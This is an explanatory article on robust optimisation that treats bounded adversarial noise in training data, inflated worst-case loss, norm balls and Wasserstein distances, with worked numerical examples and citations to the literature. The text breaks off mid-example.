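# Bounded adversarial noise in training data and the inflated loss

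## How noise in training data causes overfitting

Bounded adversarial noise is a way to describe errors in a statistical model's training data. Each recorded data point may differ from the true one by an unknown amount and in an unknown direction, but the error stays within a limit that the modeller can state. The modeller then prepares for the worst errors within that limit. The idea comes from robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics concerned with decisions that still work when their inputs are somewhat wrong. Modellers use it here to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a trained model to do worse on new data than its training results suggest.

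### Loss, training data and overfitting

Training a model requires a loss function ℓ(θ, z), which measures how badly model θ does when the data point turns out to be z. In least-squares regression, z is a set of inputs together with an outcome, θ is a list of coefficients, and the loss is the squared difference between the outcome and the prediction. A loss function can also score decisions that aren't predictions. If a newsagent orders θ papers before learning the day's demand z, the loss is a fixed amount for each unsold copy plus another fixed amount for each customer who leaves without one.

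The modeller wants a θ with a low expected loss over the true distribution of the data, P. This expected loss is the clean loss, also called the out-of-sample loss. P is unknown, though, and all the modeller has is T recorded points z₁, …, z_T. They form the empirical distribution, which puts a weight of 1/T on each record. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) puts the empirical distribution in the place of P and picks the model with the lowest average loss on the records:

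minimise over θ: (1/T) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, z_T)]

In *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022), overfitting means that this training estimate is lower than the chosen model's loss on new data. Other fields have their own names for the same effect. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) lists "optimizer's curse", "optimization bias" and the "error-maximization effect" among its names.

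ERM overfits to some extent even when every record is perfect. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) gives a short proof. Suppose we train one model on each of two independent data sets of the same size, A and B. The model from A was not trained on B, so its average loss on B is an unbiased estimate of its clean loss. The model from B has the lowest possible loss on B, so its loss there is no higher than that of the model from A. On average over data sets, then, training loss cannot exceed clean loss, and it is usually lower.

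A cautious modeller therefore wants to replace the training average with an estimate that, with high probability, is at least as large as the clean loss for every model at once. An infinite estimate would meet this requirement but be useless, so Bennouna and Van Parys look for the smallest estimate that still gives the guarantee. How small it can be depends on what went wrong with the data.

### Three sources of the gap

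Bennouna and Van Parys distinguish three causes of overfitting: statistical error, noise and misspecification.

Statistical error is the difference between a finite sample and the distribution it came from. A sample from a perfectly balanced population may happen to contain more of one class than the other, and a classifier trained by ERM will then favour the larger class at the expense of the smaller. More data cures this, slowly. For a fixed model and independent records, the variance of an average of T losses is the variance of a single loss divided by T, so the typical error is the standard deviation divided by √T. Four times the data halves it. (For the model that ERM picks after searching through many candidates, the same rate needs extra conditions on how rich the set of candidates is.)

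Noise is a small error on potentially every point. Bennouna and colleagues mention street noise and background chatter in speech recordings, and blur in photographs. Here a larger sample does not help, and it is worth seeing exactly why. The gap between clean loss and training loss splits into two parts:

clean loss − training loss = (clean loss − expected loss on records) + (expected loss on records − training loss)

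As T grows, the average over the records converges to the expected loss for *records*, errors included, so the last bracket shrinks towards zero. The bracket before it does not contain T. If the modeller knew the distribution of the errors, they might be able to correct for them, but usually nobody knows it.

Misspecification, or gross corruption, occurs when arbitrary values replace a small fraction α of the data points, through wrong labels, fake entries or failures in data collection. Unlike a noisy point, a grossly corrupted one may carry no information about the truth. The problem persists in large samples, since corrupting 1% of ten million records produces 100,000 false ones. Bennouna and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which changing 1% of spam labels defeated commercial spam filters.

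Statistical error matters most when the measurements are few but accurate, and noise does when they are plentiful but rough.

Some papers use "overfitting" more narrowly. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses it only for the effect of a finite sample and classes measurement error and outliers as "data contamination". *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) likewise separates contamination, which happens before training, from overfitting and from any shift in the data after training. The meaning matters when a paper claims that a method prevents overfitting, because a method that handles small samples very well can still fail to protect against noise.

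### An example with two values

Suppose half of the true values are −1 and half are +1, and a faulty instrument records each 0.5 too close to zero, as −0.5 or +0.5. The model is a single number θ, and its loss on a value z is the distance |z − θ|.

At θ = 0, every record has a loss of 0.5, so the training average is 0.5 for any sample size. Every true value lies at a distance of 1, so the clean loss is 1, twice the training average.

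There is no statistical error at θ = 0, because all the records give the same loss there. At θ = 0.2 both kinds of error appear. A record at +0.5 has a loss of 0.3 and one at −0.5 has a loss of 0.7, so the average depends on how many of each the sample contains. With T records, it typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.2/√T, which is 0.02 for 100 records and 0.002 for 10,000. The clean loss is still 1 (the average of 0.8 and 1.2). A hundredfold increase in data therefore removes nine tenths of the already small statistical error but doesn't reduce the gap of 0.5 between the noisy and clean losses.

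θ = 0 is a good choice, because every θ between −1 and +1 has a clean loss of 1 and no other value does better. Only the estimate of its loss is wrong, which causes harm when the modeller compares that estimate with something else. For example, a modeller relying on the records would reject an alternative with a known loss of 0.8, expecting a loss of 0.5 from θ = 0 but getting 1.

The direction of the error also matters. If the instrument had pushed the values outwards by 0.5, the records would be −1.5 and +1.5, and the average training loss at θ = 0 would be 1.5, which is above the clean loss. Noise causes overfitting when it lowers the training loss below the clean loss. It is impossible to tell from the records alone whether the noise pushed the values inwards or outwards.

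In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) describe a similar effect in a portfolio experiment with real data. They took 300 monthly returns on ten assets and computed, at eight levels of expected return, the portfolio with the lowest probability of losing money. They also computed portfolios by three robust methods, which required the return to stay acceptable for every outcome in a chosen set. Then they altered each return at random by up to 1%, a small error by the standards of most data. The loss probability of the exactly optimised portfolios rose by as much as 5–6%. With changes of up to 2%, at least one of the robust methods beat the exact solution in every case, although two of the three also did substantially worse than before. This was a single random trial, but they call such results typical.

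### What "adversarial" means

"Adversarial" means that the modeller assumes, of all the errors that could have occurred, the ones that increase the model's loss the most. No attacker is required, and in the example the errors come from an instrument. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, treat the set of possible errors as the user's belief about the data, without assigning probabilities to the errors. This set is the noise set, N, and its size is the radius, ε.

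Assuming the worst is useful because it requires little knowledge of the errors, which may depend on the true values, on each other, or on anything else. As long as each error lies in N, the true point is among the candidates the modeller considers, so the largest loss over those candidates (the inflated loss) is at least the loss at the true point. With ε = 0.5, a record at +0.5 could have come from any value between 0 and 1. The worst case for θ = 0 is 1, which happens to be correct in this example.

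The worst-case assumption usually won't be exactly right. Kuhn and colleagues note that it treats every possibility in the set equally, however unlikely, and can be too conservative to be practical. Blanchet and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that pessimism may be the wrong response depending on when the data changes. Guarding against the worst case is natural if the data will change after the modeller commits to a decision. But if the data was corrupted beforehand, the modeller can try to repair it, using an optimistic rule that looks for the plausible corrections that make the loss as small as possible. Older "errors-in-variables" methods such as total least squares take a similar approach, adjusting the inputs and outcomes until a line fits them exactly.

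In the two-value example, the optimistic rule with ε = 0.5 moves both records to zero and picks θ = 0 with a loss of 0. This choice of θ is fine, but the loss estimate is worse than the one from leaving the records alone. The optimistic approach is meant to recover the right model, while the pessimistic approach is meant to give an upper bound on the loss. Overfitting, in the sense used here, means that the loss exceeds its supposed upper bound.

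### Norms, balls and dual norms

When a data point has more than one coordinate, the modeller must choose how to measure the size of an error. A norm is a rule for doing this. It is zero only for the zero vector, it doubles when the vector doubles, and the norm of a sum of two vectors is never more than the sum of their norms. Most applications use one of three norms: the ℓ₁ norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates; the ℓ₂ norm, which is straight-line length; and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. The usual noise set is the ball of radius ε, which contains all vectors whose norm is at most ε.

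An ℓ∞ bound of ε allows every coordinate to be wrong by up to ε at the same time, while an ℓ₁ bound of ε limits the sum of the absolute errors across all coordinates to ε.

A linear model's prediction is the inner product of its coefficients θ with the inputs (multiply coordinate by coordinate, then add), so an error n in the inputs shifts the prediction by the inner product of θ and n. The dual norm of θ is the largest value this shift can take when n lies in the unit ball of the original norm. For a ball of radius ε, the largest possible shift is therefore ε times the dual norm of θ. The norms ℓ_p and ℓ_q are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1, as Bertsimas and Copenhaver set out, so ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ are dual to each other and ℓ₂ is its own dual.

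With θ = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Norm that limits the error | Most harmful error | Dual norm of θ | Largest shift in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1) | ℓ₁: 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 |
| ℓ₂ | (0.06, −0.08) | ℓ₂: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ₁ | (0, −0.1) | ℓ∞: 4 | 0.4 |

The differences between norms are modest with two inputs and grow quickly with more. For a model with 100 coefficients all equal to 1, the largest shift is 100ε, 10ε or ε, depending on which norm limits the error, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing its norm.

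### Where the idea came from

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) traces worst-case formulations of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In optimisation, Kuhn and colleagues credit Soyster with proposing in 1973 that uncertain quantities be described by a set instead of a probability distribution. Few people followed up on the proposal until the late 1990s, when, according to Bertsimas and colleagues, new theory arrived along with algorithms and computers fast enough to solve the resulting problems.

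Least squares was one of the early cases. In 1997 two groups independently looked for the coefficients that give the smallest error of fit when the data are wrong in the worst possible way within a known bound. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, described the data as "unknown but bounded". Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997), in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, wanted to avoid a flaw in total least squares, which can make large corrections to almost exact inputs merely because the outcomes fit them badly. A stated bound on the errors prevents this. Both groups found a link to regularisation, the long-standing practice of adding a penalty on large coefficients to the loss. Statisticians had often picked the strength of that penalty by trial, but in the worst-case version it follows from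 the data and the bound on their errors.

The idea became much more widely known through work on a different problem in neural networks. Researchers had found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy responded in the mid-2010s with adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered examples. Mądry and colleagues then recast this as robust optimisation, which chooses the model that minimises the average, over training points, of the largest loss within a small set around each point. This work addressed inputs that somebody tampers with after training. The formula is the same for noise in the training data, but there the training records contain the errors and the model has to perform well on the clean distribution.

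## Describing the noise: which data points may move, and how far

A worst case has no meaning until the modeller has written down which errors are possible. Bennouna and Van Parys use the simplest description, in which the error adds to the true value:

recorded point = clean point + error, or z = ξ + n, with n in N

The modeller sees z but neither ξ nor n. The noise set N contains zero, since a record may be correct. It must also be bounded, because unlimited noise could completely obscure the data.

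The modeller finds the candidates for the clean point ξ by subtracting each possible noise value n from the observed point z, so ξ = z − n. Adding the noise would give the same candidates if the noise set were a ball centred on zero, but not if it were lopsided. For example, people usually give their age in completed years, so someone aged 34.7 appears in the data as 34. The error lies between −1 and 0, and the true age between 34 and 35. A modeller who added the errors to the recorded age would search between 33 and 34 and miss the true age. Bennouna and Van Parys also exclude candidates that cannot occur, which in an image would rule out a pixel darker than black.

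### Inputs, labels or both

In a prediction problem, a record consists of inputs x and a label y, which may be a class (such as "cat") or a number (such as a price). Many papers let only the inputs move. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, build this into the distance between two records:

distance from (x, y) to (x′, y′) = ‖x − x′‖ if y = y′, and infinity otherwise

Under this rule, labels cannot change at any finite radius. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) use the same distance only for simplicity and note that their results extend to errors in the label y.

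Limiting the size of the error in y makes sense when y is a number, such as a price that may be recorded 1% too high, but makes little sense when y is a class, because mistaking "cat" for "dog" is not a small numerical error. A wrong class label is gross corruption, so the natural limit is on how many labels are wrong. Learning theorists call this agnostic noise. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) describes a version in which the inputs are exact and an adversary may change a fraction η of the labels.

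The noise set can also vary from one entry to the next. Li (2026), in *Certifying Retraining Regret through Residual Structure*, studies tables in which the outcomes are exact but some inputs are known only to lie between two limits, so each row has its own box of candidate values. Li asks how much a modeller could gain by retraining once the true values are known. In one small example, the unknown input lies between −1 and 1. The same model is optimal if the true value is −1 or 1, but retraining would improve on it if the value is 0, so checking only the two limits would miss the possible gain. The gain from retraining can therefore peak between the limits, whereas the squared loss of a fixed linear model peaks at one of them because it is a convex function of the input.

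### What each norm permits

A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, each a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The choice of norm determines how an error may be spread over them.

| Noise set | Largest equal change to all pixels at once | Largest change to one pixel alone |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball, radius 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ℓ₂ ball, radius 0.1 | 0.0036 | 0.1 |
| ℓ₂ ball, radius 2.8 | 0.1 | 1 (black to white) |

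Neither the ℓ₂ norm nor the ℓ∞ norm is stricter in general. With an ℓ₂ radius of 0.1, a change spread evenly over the whole image moves each pixel by less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A radius of 2.8 lets every pixel change by 0.1, as in the ℓ∞ ball, but it also lets seven pixels turn from black to white, which the ℓ∞ ball does not allow.

The source of the errors usually suggests which norm to use. An ℓ∞ ball suits rounding, or sensors with separate tolerances, because a large error in one coordinate doesn't limit the errors in the others. An ℓ₂ ball suits position errors. If a satellite receiver is accurate to 5 metres in any direction, the true location lies in a disc, and an ℓ∞ ball of the same radius would also include points up to 7.1 metres away. When the inputs have different units, the modeller has to rescale them first, for instance by dividing each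 one by its tolerance. Otherwise a radius of 1 might mean one degree of temperature and one pascal of pressure.

### Distribution shift as bounded noise

Bounded noise can also describe the difference between two whole distributions. *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* (Chao and Dobriban, 2023) gives the example of tissue images from several hospitals. Each hospital has its own imaging technique, which alters every picture slightly without creating outliers.

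A coupling of two distributions is a plan for moving probability between values that turns the first distribution into the second. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is at most ε exactly when some coupling moves no probability further than ε. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) relies on this equivalence, which holds because a best coupling always exists. For two samples of the same size, a coupling can match the points one to one. The clean values 1, 4 and 9 and the records 1.3, 3.8 and 9.1 are 0.3 apart, because the largest move in the best matching is from 1 to 1.3.

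The distance doesn't depend on which original point became which noisy point. If noise turned a 0 into a 10 and a 10 into a 0, both points would have moved by 10, but the original and noisy samples would contain the same values, so the distance between them would be zero. This doesn't matter in training, because the average loss is the same whatever the order of the points.

Mehrabi and colleagues remark that, under the distance that forbids label changes, errors of at most ε in the inputs correspond to an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is therefore a natural choice for per-point noise. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst expected loss over such a ball equals the expected inflated loss.

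Small shifts can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In a model that Tao and colleagues analyse, each record has one strong input, which averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, and many weak inputs, which average +η or −η. If η is 0.01, every input has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 10,000 weak inputs, the best classifier for the clean data is right 92% of the time. An adversary can reverse the link between the weak inputs and the class by lowering every weak input by 0.02 in the positive class and raising it by 0.02 in the negative class. This moves no point further than 0.02 in the ℓ∞ norm. Even with unlimited training data, the best classifier for the shifted data is right on only 50% of clean cases, no better than chance.

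### Changes that a ball cannot represent

Some small changes to a distribution lie far outside any ∞-Wasserstein ball small enough to be useful. Suppose a quantity is 0 half the time and 10 half the time, and the probabilities then change to 49% and 51%. One per cent of the probability must move from 0 to 10, so the ∞-Wasserstein distance is 10. A ball of radius 10 would include this change, but it would also let every 0 become a 10.

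Other distances treat the change as small. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible *average* movement, which here is 1% of 10, or 0.1. The total variation distance ignores how far points move. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, define it as the smallest probability, over all couplings, that two paired values differ, which here is 0.01. Adding 0.1 to every value gives a very different pattern:

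| Change | ∞-Wasserstein | Ordinary Wasserstein | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50/50 mix becomes 49/51 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Every value rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

There are also Wasserstein distances between the ordinary one and the ∞ version. The distance of order p averages the p-th power of each movement and then takes the p-th root, so long movements count for more as p grows. It never falls when p rises, as Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, point out. For the change of mix it is 0.1 at order 1, 1 at order 2 and 6.3 at order 10, and it approaches 10. A bound on the largest movement therefore limits the average movement too, but a bound on the average says little about the largest. (An average limit is a shared budget, which lets an adversary save on some points and spend more on others.)

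Ordinary sampling often changes the proportions in the data. Only 8% of 100-draw samples from the 50/50 source contain exactly 50 zeros, and the other 92% are at an ∞-Wasserstein distance of 10 from the source. With 10,000 draws, less than 1% of samples have an exact split, even though the proportions tend to be closer to 50/50. A noise ball of moderate size therefore gives no protection against statistical error in data like these. Total variation has a different weakness with finite samples, because the distance between a continuous distribution and a sample from it does not shrink to zero however large the sample grows (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019, *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*).

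### Corruption before or after sampling

The modeller also has to consider when the errors arise. Zhu and colleagues define two adversaries. An oblivious adversary replaces the clean distribution with another one within the permitted distance, and the records are independent draws from the replacement. An adaptive adversary inspects the clean sample and then alters its points. A miscalibrated camera acts like an oblivious adversary. Someone who edits a finished data set can act as an adaptive one, and so can software that adjusts each value based on all the others.

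With a per-point limit, the adaptive adversary is at least as strong as the oblivious one. If the replacement distribution is within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the clean one, a coupling gives a possibly random rule for moving each clean value by at most ε. The adaptive adversary can apply that rule to every point in the sample, which gives the records the same distribution as under the oblivious adversary. When the limit applies only on average, Blanc and Valiant need an extra step, because an unlucky sample can push the total movement over the budget.

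The adaptive adversary can do more damage than the oblivious one because it can add to the sample's random error. Suppose we estimate a mean by averaging 100 normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1, and each value may be wrong by up to 0.1. Without adversarial noise, the expected squared error is 0.01. An oblivious adversary can do little better than push every value the same way by 0.1, which raises the error to about 0.02. An adaptive adversary who knows the true mean can see whether the sample average is too high or too low and push every value further in that direction, which raises the error to about 0.036. With 10,000 values, the error is 0.0101 under the oblivious adversary and 0.0117 under the adaptive one, so most of the advantage disappears. Zhu and colleagues note that the two adversaries coincide in the limit of infinite data.

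The median resists outliers better than the average does, but it also moves when all the values shift together. No method can detect such a shift from the records alone, because they look exactly like records from a clean source with a different mean. For normal data and squared error, Chao and Dobriban prove that the sample mean has the lowest worst-case error of any estimator. They limit the root-mean-square movement of the data points, and their result holds however large that limit is.

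The timing matters far more for some algorithms. Blanc and colleagues consider one that accepts a sample of fair coin tosses if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. In a large sample this happens about 1% of the time, and an oblivious adversary who slightly biases the coin barely changes that rate. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and change a few tosses to force either outcome.

Blanc and Valiant prove that a modeller can always remove an adaptive adversary's advantage by collecting a larger sample and running the algorithm on a random part of it. This may require much more data, since in their theorem the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the original size, so doubling the original requires sixteen times as much data. They also show that some tasks need substantially more data against an adaptive adversary.

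Worst-case training with a per-point limit does not need this precaution, because its upper bound on the average loss over the clean sample holds no matter which adversary moved the points.

### Setting the radius from knowledge of the noise

That guarantee depends on the radius ε. According to Tao and colleagues, the inflated loss may fall below the clean loss if the modeller's ε is smaller than the true limit, while if ε is larger, the upper bound still holds but may be loose.

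Sometimes the radius follows from how the data were produced. A kitchen scale accurate to 2 grams gives ε = 2 grams. Rounding to the nearest whole number changes each input by at most 0.5, so the errors lie in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5. With four inputs, an ℓ₂ ball needs a radius of 0.5 × √4 = 1 to cover the same errors.

Many instruments have a typical error but no strict limit on it. For these, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, look for a radius c that the noise exceeds with probability at most η. If the modeller knows the full distribution of the noise, they can find c by simulation. If they know only its mean and its matrix of second moments, E[vvᵀ] (which together determine the covariance), Xu and colleagues compute the highest probability of exceeding c across all distributions with those moments. They do this by solving a semidefinite program, a kind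 of optimisation over matrices that computers solve efficiently. They then find c by bisection, raising it when this probability is above η and lowering it when the probability is below η.

In their set-up the vector v holds the errors of a single input across all the records, so c limits many points together. When the errors average zero, the bound reduces to a simple formula:

probability that ‖v‖₂ ≥ c is at most (sum of the variances) / c²

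For 100 thermometer readings whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, the variances sum to 4, so η = 5% requires c = √(4/0.05), or about 8.9. This value assumes that we know only the moments of the errors. If we also knew that the errors were independent and normal, 2.2 would be enough.

The same inequality applies to the errors in a single record, but the meaning of η changes. With three sensors that each have a standard deviation of 0.2, a radius of 1.5 covers each record with a probability of about 95%. In a table of 1,000 records, as many as 50 could be expected to fall outside. To have a 95% chance of covering all of them by this method, the modeller must allow each record only a 0.005% chance of falling outside, and c rises to 49. For independent normal errors, c would be about 0.95. The moment bound is therefore too weak to set a useful per-point radius for a large table,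 and knowing something about the tails of the noise can allow a much smaller radius. Random noise in many dimensions requires an even larger ball, and modellers who know little about the noise usually tune the radius on data instead.

### When labels stop being correct

A large radius also makes it less plausible to assume, as Tao and colleagues do, that every input within ε of a given input has the same correct label. This is reasonable for a photograph of a cat and a small ε, but changing a few pixels can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. If two records with different labels lie less than 2ε apart, their balls overlap, and no classifier can match both labels on an input in the overlap.

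With noisy training data, the inflated loss is an upper bound on the loss at the clean input under a weaker condition, that the recorded label is correct for that input. Other inputs in the ball may then have a different correct label, so the inflated loss may also penalise a model for classifying some of them correctly.

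## The inflated loss, and when worst-case training becomes an ordinary average

The inflated loss of a model θ at a record z is the largest loss it has at any candidate for the clean point:

ℓᴺ(θ, z) = maximum of ℓ(θ, z − n) over all n in N for which z − n is a possible value

Suppose a newsagent loses 1 for each unsold paper and 2 for each customer who leaves without one. The recorded demand for a day is 98, which may be wrong by up to 5. With an order of 100, two papers go unsold at the recorded demand, a loss of 2. The loss would be 7 if the true demand were 93 and 6 if it were 103, so the inflated loss is 7. An order of 97 also has a loss of 2 at the recorded demand, because one customer goes without a paper, but its inflated loss is 12, which occurs at a demand of 103.

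Because N contains zero, the inflated loss is never below the ordinary loss. Enlarging N can raise it but cannot lower it.

### Moving the maximum inside the average

For a fixed model θ, we want the highest average loss over all the data sets that could lie behind the records. Choosing such a data set means choosing one error for each record:

worst average = maximum over n₁, …, n_T in N of (1/T) · [ℓ(θ, z₁ − n₁) + … + ℓ(θ, z_T − n_T)]

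This looks like a search over combinations. With 100 records and three candidates for each, there are 3¹⁰⁰ data sets, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. However, each error appears in only one term of the sum, and the choice of n₁ doesn't restrict the choice of n₂. We can therefore maximise each term separately, which takes only 300 evaluations of the loss and gives the average inflated loss:

worst average = (1/T) · [ℓᴺ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓᴺ(θ, z_T)]

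In any allowed data set, each record's loss is at most its inflated loss, so the worst average is at most the average inflated loss. Conversely, we can pick for every record an error that attains its inflated loss. These errors all lie in N, so together they give an allowed data set whose average loss equals the average inflated loss.

Worst-case training then chooses θ to minimise the average inflated loss. As Bennouna and Van Parys remark, this differs from ERM only in the loss function, so ERM methods apply as long as the modeller can evaluate ℓᴺ.

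The worst errors depend on θ, so the training algorithm has to find them again whenever the model changes, instead of working out the worst data set once and training on it. For the newsagent, the worst demand is 93 with an order of 100 and 103 with an order of 97.

### The same result for distributions

Besides these data sets, the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the observed distribution contains distributions that split the weight of a record, for instance by moving half of it up and half of it down. Splitting cannot raise the worst-case loss, because an average of the losses at several candidates is at most the largest of them.

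The general proof uses a coupling. For any distribution Q in the ball, some coupling pairs each observed value z with a value ξ no more than ε away. The loss at ξ is then at most the inflated loss at z, and taking expectations over all the pairs gives

expected loss under Q ≤ expected inflated loss under the observed distribution

Moving every z to its worst candidate makes this an equality. Mehrabi and colleagues quote the result for any observed distribution with finitely many values, which includes every data set.

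Kuhn and colleagues describe the same ball using a transport cost. Moving probability further than ε costs 1 per unit of probability, and shorter moves cost 0. The ball contains exactly the distributions that can be reached at a total cost of zero. A zero total means that no probability moves further than ε, so the limit applies to each point separately. Bennouna and colleagues define the cost with a general noise set instead of a ball of radius ε, and show that standard adversarial training minimises the resulting worst-case expectation.

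### The guarantee for the clean loss

Suppose the clean distribution P is within an ∞-Wasserstein distance of ε from the observed distribution. Then P is one of the distributions in the ball, and its expected loss cannot exceed the worst case:

clean loss of θ ≤ expected inflated loss of θ on the records, for every θ

Tao and colleagues prove this for classifiers trained on inputs that someone has altered. Bennouna and Van Parys prove a version that also allows gross corruption.

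The inequality holds for all models at once, so it holds for the model that training selects, even after a search through millions of candidates. The number of candidates usually does matter for statistical error, because a longer search is more likely to find a model that fits the sample by chance.

We can also compare the selected model with θ*, the model that has the lowest clean loss. The selected model has the lowest average inflated loss, so its clean loss is at most the average inflated loss of θ*. Each candidate is within ε of a record, which is itself within ε of the clean point, so each candidate is within 2ε of the clean point. Therefore

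clean loss of the selected model ≤ loss of θ* on clean data, inflated with radius 2ε

If the loss of θ* stays low under errors of size 2ε, worst-case training is certain to find a model with a low clean loss. If θ* is very sensitive to such errors, this inequality gives only a weak guarantee.

All of this compares two whole distributions. With a finite sample, the average inflated loss is always at least the average loss on the clean versions of *the same T points*, but those clean points may not represent P well.

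### Why no smaller bound is always valid

An upper bound may be valid but needlessly high. Bennouna and Van Parys prove in their Theorem 2.3 that this one cannot be lowered without losing the guarantee in some case. They consider any rule that computes an estimate from the observed distribution and never falls below the clean loss, whatever the clean distribution is and whichever errors from N have occurred. Any such rule must give at least the average inflated loss, for every model and every observed distribution. (Their theorem also allows a fraction of false points strictly below α. For noise alone, where α is zero, the condition has to read "at most α".)

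For noise alone, the proof starts by fixing θ and moving each record to its worst candidate. The resulting distribution could be the true clean one, because adding the corresponding errors from N gives exactly the observed records. In that case the clean loss equals the average inflated loss, so a valid rule must give an estimate at least that high. The rule depends only on the observed records, so it must give the same estimate even when the true clean loss is lower.

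The result assumes that the modeller knows only that the errors lie in N. Knowing more can allow a tighter bound. For example, suppose the errors average zero and are independent of the clean values. Then, for a fixed guess θ, the expected value of (z − θ)² is already higher on the records than on clean values, by the variance of the errors, so the modeller doesn't need to inflate this loss.

The theorem also applies to each model separately. For the newsagent, the bound of 7 for an order of 100 is exact if the true demand was 93, and the bound of 12 for an order of 97 is exact if it was 103. The two bounds cannot both be exact on the same day. If the demand was 93, the order of 97 loses only 4 and is the better choice, although its bound is higher. The ranking of models by worst-case loss may therefore differ from their ranking by actual loss.

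### Noise in training, in use, or in both

For errors that appear only when the model is in use, Bennouna and colleagues write the inflated loss as the maximum of ℓ(θ, z + δ), adding the error instead of subtracting it. The sign makes no difference for a ball centred on zero.

When the noise set is lopsided, the direction of the search depends on whether the noise is in the training data or in the inputs the model will receive. If the training data give ages in completed years, the search runs upwards from each recorded age. If the training ages are exact and the model will receive completed years, the search runs downwards, so for an age of 34.7 it covers 33.7 to 34.7.

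With a ball, the same formula covers both cases because distance is symmetric. The guarantee only requires the distribution the model is used on to lie within ε of the distribution in the training data, regardless of which one is clean.

The interpretation of the expected inflated loss depends on whether the errors occur before or after training. An attacker who alters inputs after training can inspect the finished model and choose the worst error for it, so the expected inflated loss is the loss such an attacker would cause. Errors in training data occur before the model exists. They may happen to be the worst ones for the model that training selects, but often they aren't, and then the inflated loss is higher than the loss the modeller will experience.

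If both the training data and the data in use contain errors, the radii add. Suppose these errors are at most ε₁ and ε₂ respectively, measured in the same norm. The observed distribution is within ε₁ of the clean one, which is within ε₂ of the distribution in use, so by the triangle inequality the total distance is at most ε₁ + ε₂. Pixel errors of up to 0.02 in training photographs and 0.03 in later photographs therefore require an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, which covers the case where the two errors point in opposite directions. But if the same miscalibrated camera takes all the photographs, both sets can follow the same distorted distribution. The distance between them is then zero, and a modeller who only needs good predictions on that camera's photographs doesn't need to inflate the loss for noise.

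### A correct estimate without a better decision

In the earlier example, the true values were −1 and +1, the instrument recorded −0.5 and +0.5, and the loss was |z − θ|. An error of up to 0.5 can always move the point directly away from θ, so the inflated loss is

ℓᴺ(θ, z) = |z − θ| + 0.5

At θ = 0, inflation raises the reported loss from 0.5 to 1, the true clean loss. But it adds the same 0.5 at every other θ, so the θ with the lowest average loss does not change. A valid bound therefore does not necessarily produce a better model.

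The corrected estimate is still useful for comparisons with something outside the model, such as the alternative with a known loss of 0.8, which the modeller would now choose.

The bound can be loose. In the same example, if the instrument had pushed the values outwards to −1.5 and +1.5, the average inflated loss at θ = 0 would be 2, twice the clean loss.

It also shows that the guarantee covers the clean versions of the training points, but not the full distribution. Suppose the modeller has only three records: 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Training picks θ = 0.5, with an average loss of 0.33 and an average inflated loss of 0.83. The average loss on the clean versions, 1, 1 and −1, is also 0.83. But in the full distribution, −1 and +1 are equally common, and the clean loss of θ = 0.5 is 1. The remaining gap of 0.17 is statistical error.

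Inflation changes the decision when it adds more to some models' losses than to others'. For the records 0, 0 and 3, with squared loss and ε = 1, ERM gives the mean, θ = 1. Minimizing the average inflated loss, (|z − θ| + 1)², gives θ = 2/3.

| | θ = 1 (ERM) | θ = 2/3 (worst-case training) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss if the records are exact | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| Average inflated loss | 5.67 | 5.56 |

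Worst-case training lowers the bound by 0.11 here, but raises the loss by the same amount if the records are exact. Whether the new model is better than ERM depends on the true values. If they are −1, −1 and 3, their mean is 1/3 and θ = 2/3 is closer to it, but if they are 1, 1 and 3, the mean is 5/3 and ERM does better.

### What happens when points share a budget

The maximum can be moved inside the sum because each point has its own budget. Suppose instead that the limit applies only to the average size of the errors.

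In a small example, a linear model's predictions miss the outcome by 1 on each of four records. Only the inputs contain errors, the weight vector has a dual norm of 1, and ε = 0.5. An input error of size b can then increase a miss from 1 to 1 + b. With per-point budgets, each miss can grow to 1.5, so the average squared loss can reach 1.5² = 2.25.

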